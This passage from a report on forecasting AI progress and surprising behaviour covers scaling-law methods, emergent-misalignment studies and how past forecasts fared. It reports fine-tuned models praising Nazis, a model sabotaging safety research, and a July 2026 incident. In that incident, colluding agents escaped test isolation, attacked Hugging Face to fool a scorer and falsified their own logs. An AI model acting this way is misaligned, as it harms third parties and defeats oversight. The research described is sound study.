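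Changes inside a model might also give warning of a new ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured how varied one 2.8-billion-parameter model's internal activity was on a hard task, and reports that this variety fell and then recovered about 49,000 training steps before the model could do the task. The same measure gave no warning on seven standard benchmarks, which the paper's theory had predicted because those tasks were easy for the model. These results are too little evidence to use in a forecast.

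### Learning from thousands of existing models

Outsiders who can't train a series of models can still compare the ones that developers have released. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 7,000 of them. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. For models trained with 10^24 operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a test of difficult mathematics.

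They fitted this boundary to the models released in one period and checked it on those from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, developers kept getting better results from the same compute, so the boundary moved up. The check covered only amounts of compute used in both periods, so it shows that the boundary often lasts for a few months, but not that it can be extended to larger models. A developer's model can also score well below the boundary.

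Another approach is to train a neural network to make the forecasts. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used the records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Their network takes the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the probabilities the model gives to individual words, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves that predict score from loss, even though the S-curves were given the model's actual future loss.

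Hu and colleagues argue that averaging the loss throws away useful information, because two models can have the same average while being good at predicting different words. A version of their network that received only past scores still beat the S-curves on nine of the ten task groups they report separately. In these runs, a model's earlier scores usually predicted its later scores better than its true future loss did.

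The network predicts the rest of a run that has already begun, and the final model has only five times the compute of the last version it was given. That could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but it isn't a forecast of a model that nobody has started to train. The largest models in the test had only 12 billion parameters.

### What a loss forecast leaves out

Most of these methods predict the scores of a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers then add post-training, tools and time to reason, which can raise scores without lowering the model's loss on predicting text.

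When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI found that it did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. By 2026 that was true for only some abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models without post-training were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. A loss forecast is therefore more useful for predicting what a model will know than how well it will solve problems. That may be why the three Claude Sonnet models with nearly the same loss after pretraining had different capability scores.

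Zhang and colleagues also found that, without post-training, models with more compute quite often scored lower than models with less. The best results after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. This may be because some models have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out but that post-training makes usable.

However, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for which researchers trained 64 models from scratch, warns that a skill missing after pretraining can be hard to add in post-training. Pretraining loss still gives some indication of the abilities post-training can build on, but it doesn't show how capable a developer will make the model.

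Extra attempts have a similar effect. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. If a computer can check the answers, the extra attempts make the model far more useful without changing its loss. A forecaster can't add a fixed bonus for this, because Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts helped more when a model had been trained with more compute, and they had to include that interaction in their formula. The effects of long reasoning and tool use are harder to describe in a formula, because developers keep inventing new ways to do both. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter.

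A developer could account for these effects by giving every small model the same post-training, tools and time to reason as the large one. The hinted forecasts offer some support for this approach, since four of the five model families in that study had already been through post-training. But small models may be too weak to benefit from reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reward. Extrapolating from them would then leave out gains that appear only at larger sizes.

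### Why developers and outsiders disagree

Developers who describe scaling as predictable usually mean scaling under one training recipe. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with "the same methodology". *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang et al., 2026) found that if developers adjust settings such as depth, batch size and learning rate together as models grow, they can predict the loss throughout training as well as its final value.

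*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that the pretraining text affects the relationship between loss and test results more than any other part of the training recipe. Two models trained on the same text to a similar loss do about equally well on tests, even if the rest of their training setup differs.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds even for abilities that nobody can predict. A developer can therefore choose between two model designs by comparing their losses, without knowing what either will be able to do. Scaling is predictable enough for such decisions, but that predictability is much less useful to a government that wants to know whether next year's model will be able to design a pathogen.

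Outsiders usually compare models that differ in data, post-training and testing setup, often without knowing the details. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and compute. Data alone can make a large difference. According to *Physics of Language Models*, Nvidia found that 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of compute differed by 3 to 7 points on an average of ten tests, depending on which collection of web text they had learned from. A forecast based only on compute would miss these differences. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the errors of ordinary S-curves were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

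Some of the disagreement may come from how much tuning researchers can do. Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Two teams could therefore disagree in good faith about whether small models are useful for prediction if one tried a dozen settings and the other tried hundreds.

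Developers also choose which successes to publish. OpenAI recorded some of its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, which is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. It said it planned to do the same for more abilities and hoped other developers would too. Anthropic makes such forecasts, and METR saw some during its confidential assessment, but outsiders can't count how many were wrong.

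The developers' advantage also shrinks when they change how they train their models, as they do for most new generations. They can forecast a run that starts next month from small models trained in the same way, but they may not yet know what data or post-training a model a year away will use. In *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4*, an outside forecaster reports that their forecast of GPT-4 did fairly well by extending the trends from GPT-3, but it assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advance. A forecast from loss that made the same assumption in the summer of 2024 would have missed the gains of the first reasoning models, which came out that September and owed much of their improvement to reinforcement learning.

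## Why unexpected behaviour is harder to predict than ability

Every method for predicting a large model's scores starts from a task that somebody has already chosen and tried on smaller models. If nobody has thought of a behaviour, nobody has tested for it, so there are no earlier results to extrapolate from.

Behaviour is hard to forecast even after somebody has thought of it. Most abilities improve with more compute, so a forecaster can at least guess the direction. Unwanted behaviour has no usual direction, because developers train against it once they notice it. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of whether models exceed their authorised target. Low rates also matter more for unwanted behaviour than for ability, since a model that sabotages 1% of its work is dangerous, while one that solves 1% of problems is of little use.

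Unexpected behaviour has so far come mainly from narrow training that changes how a model behaves on other tasks, conditions that tests don't reproduce, interaction among many agents, and events so rare that they appear only when a model is used very heavily.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI found that teaching a model one bad habit could make it behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" refers to unexpected behaviour rather than a new ability.

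Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how researchers accidentally found that training a model on insecure code can change its answers to unrelated questions. They were studying whether models can describe habits picked up in fine-tuning. One data set had 6,000 requests for simple code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, with no warning about it. After training on these, GPT-4o rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was fair. It also rated its alignment with human values at only 40, so the researchers decided to check. The model refused to give a recipe for napalm. But when asked harmless questions about its wishes or what to do when bored, it sometimes called for AI to enslave humans, praised Nazis or recommended dangerous drugs.

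The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In a talk, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, described the comparisons the group used to narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Often misaligned |
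| Secure code | Not misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a reason | Almost never misaligned |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Very different pattern, with little misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
| Number sequences that include 666 and 911 | Misaligned when the question resembles the training format |

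The same kind of insecure code had almost no effect when the user had asked for it, so the code alone can't explain the result. Someone checking the training data for flawed code would not have known which data set was harmful.

Smaller models would also have been a poor guide. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them more often than GPT-4o. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not recognise why hiding a flaw from a novice is malicious. This can't fully explain the difference, because other data sets did affect weaker models. The amount of data also matters. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that 500 different examples had little effect. A pilot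 study with a small model or a small data set could easily have missed the effect.

Evans reports that misaligned answers and insecure code both became more common gradually during training. A forecaster could have tracked the misaligned answers from early in the run, but nobody training a model to write code would have thought to measure them.

### What researchers expected

Before publishing, Truthful AI surveyed other researchers who didn't know its results, as Evans recounts in Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment*. They read a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, calls this evidence of "an alarming gap in our understanding of model alignment".

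Evans calls it "a little survey", and ratings of surprise can't be scored like probabilities. But it was an easier test than real forecasting, because respondents saw the actual result on a list. Someone predicting the result in 2024 would first have had to imagine that training a model on code with security flaws might affect its choice of dinner guests.

After publication, many people called the result obvious, but Mowshowitz doubts that most of them had expected it. One commentator, Colin Fraser, claimed to have predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways, and was still surprised by the result. The prediction was correct but did not specify which preferences would change. Evans replied to the sceptics that a good theory should also explain the comparisons, such as why the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code.

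### Explanations that came afterwards

The best-known explanation comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for what had changed, using a tool that separates the model's internal activity into millions of patterns called features. Ten features influenced misalignment especially strongly, and the most important seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

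On this account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and rewarding it for bad advice brings out the bad ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning several models, they measured how far each model's internal activity on 822 questions was from its activity on the fine-tuning examples. After fine-tuning, the closer questions drew more malicious answers. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between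 distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. The two explanations may be compatible, since fine-tuning could change the model's persona features while distance from the training data affects where the change is visible.

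Li and colleagues call emergent misalignment "predictable", but their method predicts something narrower than the original discovery. Someone who already suspects that a model will give malicious answers can use it to rank questions by how malicious those answers will be. Li and colleagues also chose questions because they had plausible evil answers, and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes a lot of noise. Anyone could have measured the same distances in 2024, but would have had no reason to grade the answers for evil.

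Similar experiments can still have different results. Evans describes a study in which Anthropic let a Claude model learn to cheat on coding tasks, in conditions close to its normal training. The model became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research. Wang and colleagues also studied cheating on real coding tasks, and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

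Harmless training data can also have odd effects. Truthful AI trained models on about 200 examples of bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. Some of the models then behaved as if they were living in the 19th century, named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed the period's views about women. The researchers found this by accident too, and they still don't know why it happens with some models and not others.

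In another experiment, researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model often picked up the preference, but usually only if both models came from the same original model. Someone inspecting the numbers could not have foreseen this.

Unintended changes of this kind have also happened outside experiments. Developers keep "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, to measure how much harm a model could do without safeguards. Evans reports that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out somewhat misaligned, although Anthropic only wanted them to be obedient.

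### Conditions that tests miss

A developer who knows about emergent misalignment can test for it but can still miss it by asking the wrong questions. Truthful AI trained a model on recipes that were normal, except that those with fish or seafood also included something poisonous. The model gave sensible advice, such as freelancing, when asked how to make money quickly, but it suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

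Some remedies make this problem worse. Developers can mix in good examples, train the model on good behaviour afterwards, or use a training prompt that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. Evans says all three help a lot, and the model then looks almost fully aligned on ordinary questions. But the misalignment can return when a question resembles the original bad data. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples fully removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but they measured it on 44 prompts, which can't cover every context in which it might return.

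Evans still thinks developers need behavioural tests, because methods that look only inside a model don't work well enough. If the misalignment is accidental, testing a huge variety of situations may at least reveal slightly worse behaviour in some of them, which researchers can then investigate. This is a reasonable hope for a model that answers questions, but it is less reassuring for agents, because their situations can include other agents.

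### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. Each agent had to exploit one specified flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, examines what happened over six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

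The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer would check their work. They had little need to steal answers, because they had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. Many couldn't do so, because 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible that way, by the benchmark developers' estimate. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, so the agents could have got full marks by simply submitting the flags.

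*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists what Cotra had wrong on joining the investigation. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, that reports of them "leaving notes" for one another might be garbled, and that they wanted the answer keys. Cotra was also surprised that agents often risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, sometimes under pressure from other agents, and that they worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all apparently small tests. An expert made these mistakes after the event had happened and OpenAI had announced it, and predicting it in advance would have been harder.

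Interaction made the group's behaviour very different from anything a test of one agent could have shown. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start a message board without prompting. A test of ten separate agents would have about a 1% chance of including one, but a group of 20,000 would include about 20. Once a board exists, the other agents only have to find it. Of the 533 agents active on the main board when the attack began to spread, over 90% quickly joined. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate in other settings could have contributed. If so, this would be another case of training that generalised in an unwanted way.

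The incident had some precedent. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. In early July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the affected system. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could have forecast more rule-breaking and more messages. It would have been much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would divide up the work of attacking another company because of a mistake about how OpenAI would grade them.

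The motive is less certain than the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. They also couldn't run the main model involved, and they didn't investigate how it had acquired these tendencies.

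Now that the behaviour is known, people can try to extrapolate from it. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and GPT-6 Astra's 0% on OpenAI's later test is evidence against one, though that test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI knew to look for.

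### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some behaviour surprises developers only because they tested too little. If a model does something in one answer in a million, a test of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 1,000 times.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare behaviours from a small test. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show the behaviour. When nearly every answer is fine, this gives more information than recording whether each answer shows the behaviour. One request may have a chance of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, even if neither has produced a bad answer yet.

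Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how that top end should grow. If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, the forecast is

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula has the same shape as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's success on coding problems, with the number of requests in place of compute. Suppose k is about 0.3, so that ten times as many requests halve −ln Q:

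| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous request produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 32% |

With these invented numbers, a developer who collected one answer to each of 1,000 requests would have about a 6% chance of seeing the behaviour. Users who sent 100,000 requests would almost certainly see it.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests asking Claude models for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most dangerous request among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close. The average error across all settings was still about fiftyfold, so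 some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the requests instead of using only the top ten, had an average error of about 250-fold and usually underestimated the danger.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate. In a smaller test with complete answers, the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of the highest probability there were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

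This is good evidence that rare behaviour can be predicted when extrapolating up to about a thousandfold. Going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones would be a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues think this would work but had no practical way to check. They also assume that future requests will be of the same kind as those in the test, which may not hold because attackers change their methods and users find new uses for a model.

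The formula also requires researchers to define a bad answer before they can estimate how likely it is. It couldn't have revealed that training a model on insecure code leads it to praise Nazis, but it could have estimated how often that would happen once someone had thought to ask. Examining the inside of a model may help researchers decide what to ask. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic-persona feature sometimes signalled misalignment before it appeared in the answers they sampled. Such a feature can flag a general change in character without a list of specific misdeeds, though so far only for a kind of misalignment that researchers had already discovered.

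This sort of forecast could have suited OpenAI's agents, because they had used message boards in training and so the company had a specific behaviour to forecast. A developer could have estimated the chance that at least one agent in tens of thousands would try to contact the others. Predicting what would follow would have been much harder, because the calculation of total risk treats each request as separate, while on the message board one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did next.

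## How recent forecasts turned out, and who was closest

Since late 2024, several groups have predicted AI benchmark scores and company revenue a year or more ahead. These predictions are easier to check than predictions of new behaviour, which can't be scored if nobody thought to ask the question. Most of the forecasts that have come due were too low. How far off they were depended heavily on the question, and sometimes on the month when people answered it.

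### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The fullest test so far is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The organisers asked for predictions of the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and of some effects outside the laboratory. They received answers from 421 people. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

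| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, reported faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

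On RE-Bench, the code a model is given scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. Its reported scores raised the starting figures to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench median was off by 20 points or more. The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

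Individual answers varied much more than the medians suggest. Some respondents gave an 80% range, meaning that they thought the result had an 80% chance of falling inside it:

| Question | Ranges given | Share that contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 87% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73% |
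| Cybench | 130 | 70% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 111 | 58% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what well-judged ranges should achieve. But a few people carelessly predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI estimates is the highest possible. Small groups could also be very wrong. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 15 people answered the same FrontierMath question. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* gives their combined forecast as 65.7%, which was 25 points too high.

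The worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high". Epoch AI counts this as having happened, because the models could by then give non-experts meaningful help. But OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025, and *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) said the question would probably be left unresolved for that reason.

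### FrontierMath, predicted well for 2025 and badly for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered questions about AI roughly monthly since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and the institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best AI score on the FrontierMath benchmark was 19% when the panel first forecast it. The median expert predicted a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then.

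Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists predicted. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Models passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

The dates on which people answered explain the AI Digest respondents' better results more than enthusiasm for AI does. Enthusiasm can't be the main reason, because Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and still missed by 62 points.

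In the AI Digest survey, the median for FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the median for forecasts made afterwards was about 10 points above it. The overall median of 40% looks accurate because it combines forecasts that were much too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been its worst benchmark forecast.

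Todd answered at an unlucky time. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored at most 18.7%, compared with 24% in OpenAI's. The record was 19% in the summer, so someone looking at Epoch AI's figures would have seen hardly any progress since o3, but the record then doubled within months.

Todd also blames a failure to appreciate the S-curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The score had risen from 2% to 19%, and adding another 17 points gives 36%, close to Todd's forecast. But that rise multiplied the odds of success by about 11.5, and multiplying them by 11.5 again gives 73%. That would have been a far better forecast for the end of 2026, although still 21 points below the September score. The remaining error comes from the speed of progress in 2026.

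In May 2025 an Epoch AI researcher expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by December and thought 75% a reasonable forecast. This proved too optimistic, and one reason given afterwards was that the forecast put too much weight on o3's sudden jump. A forecaster who responded by trusting sudden jumps less would have done worse in 2026.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming-contest problems, were also too low. The median expert predicted 14% for the end of 2026, and models soon reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, who had predicted 23%, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

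### A famous problem solved 28 years early

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. The question's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in the field. People had solved only one of them by 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

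These researchers expected some kinds of progress to be fast. For the previous survey in the series, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecasts gave several milestones at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a common criticism of such surveys, that optimists about AI may be more likely to take part. If so, their forecasts should have been too early, but the mathematics forecast was decades too late.

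By late 2025 opinion had changed a lot. Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Substantially helping is easier than solving, so some of the change came from the wording. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81% and another quarter giving 30% or less.

In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Some panellists with high forecasts cited this remark, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored such remarks or dismissed them as corporate publicity. OpenAI reached a solution first, about 20 months after the remark, but the panellists who took it seriously had a much better idea of the timing.

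Todd gave the event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. One event can't refute a 7% forecast, but the hundreds of other solutions make bad luck a weak explanation, and Todd doesn't use it. Todd had expected a wider gap between AI performance on problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and on problems that need a new idea.

### Grading *AI 2027*

By contrast, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared its numerical predictions with what happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events of one year in the scenario take about 18 months. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the preliminary figure to about 75%, or 16 months.

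The average hides large differences:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Behind the predicted pace |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on pace |

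The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the model Lifland and Kokotajlo had meant to use, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they published, which contained a mistake.

The scenario ran too fast by a third to a half, but it was still one of the better forecasts of its time, and Todd lists it among the most accurate. Some of its predictions were too low. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The actual research speed-up was behind the scenario's pace in February, but by November it was ahead, according to the AI Futures Project's reading of METR's assessment.

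The grade is also harsher than it would be for an ordinary forecast. *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely. They considered delays more likely than even faster progress, so their median dates were later than the ones in the story.

### Superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and the public

Todd's ranking puts company leaders closest, AI experts next, and superforecasters and the public last. AI experts, superforecasters and the public differ little on most questions for which LEAP has published answers from all three. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts, along with predicted dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The last row, from Good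 Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is about a test of forecasting itself.

| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year in which AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2033 | 2030 | 2028 |

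All three groups predicted slower progress than occurred. METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. By November the longest 50% horizons were about a working week, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours if METR's usual five-to-one ratio between the two still holds. By July AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

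On these questions the superforecasters were closer than the experts, although Todd ranks the superforecasters lower. In the first LEAP surveys they had expected slightly less progress than the experts. But between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact on society about twice as much as the experts did, while the public's estimates hardly changed. Murphy and colleagues also found very little difference between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, so technical knowledge of AI doesn't seem to have given anyone a large advantage.

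Company leaders are harder to place because they rarely answer the same questions. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. That is a smaller error than researchers made about mathematics, where something they expected to take 30 years took less than two. But a prediction that takes three times as long as promised still fails if it came with a date. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists twelve well-known predictions, of which five have come due. Three of the five came from company leaders, and all three failed:

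- Elon Musk of xAI expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90% of code.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The only correct forecast on the list came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher outside the companies. He had bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did.

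The verdict on Altman shows how much a grade depends on the grader. *AI 2027* contained a similar prediction, that AI systems in 2025 would "function more like employees", and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate. Company leaders mostly make predictions this loose, so a grader's sympathy can decide whether they count as nearly right or nearly all wrong.

### Why the forecasts were too low

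Outdated starting figures account for a surprising amount of the error. AI Digest told its respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45%. Its revenue figure for OpenAI was four months old. LEAP's panel started from a time horizon of 1.5 hours, although Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and METR was about to measure it. The table applies the growth implied by each median forecast to the newer starting figure. For Cybench, this is growth in the odds of success.

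| Forecast | Starting figure, given and newer | Median forecast | Same growth from the newer figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35%, 45% | 62% | 71% | 82% |
| Revenue, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion, $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $22 billion | $30.4 billion |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (experts) | 1.5 hours, 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 7 hours | About 8 hours by November |

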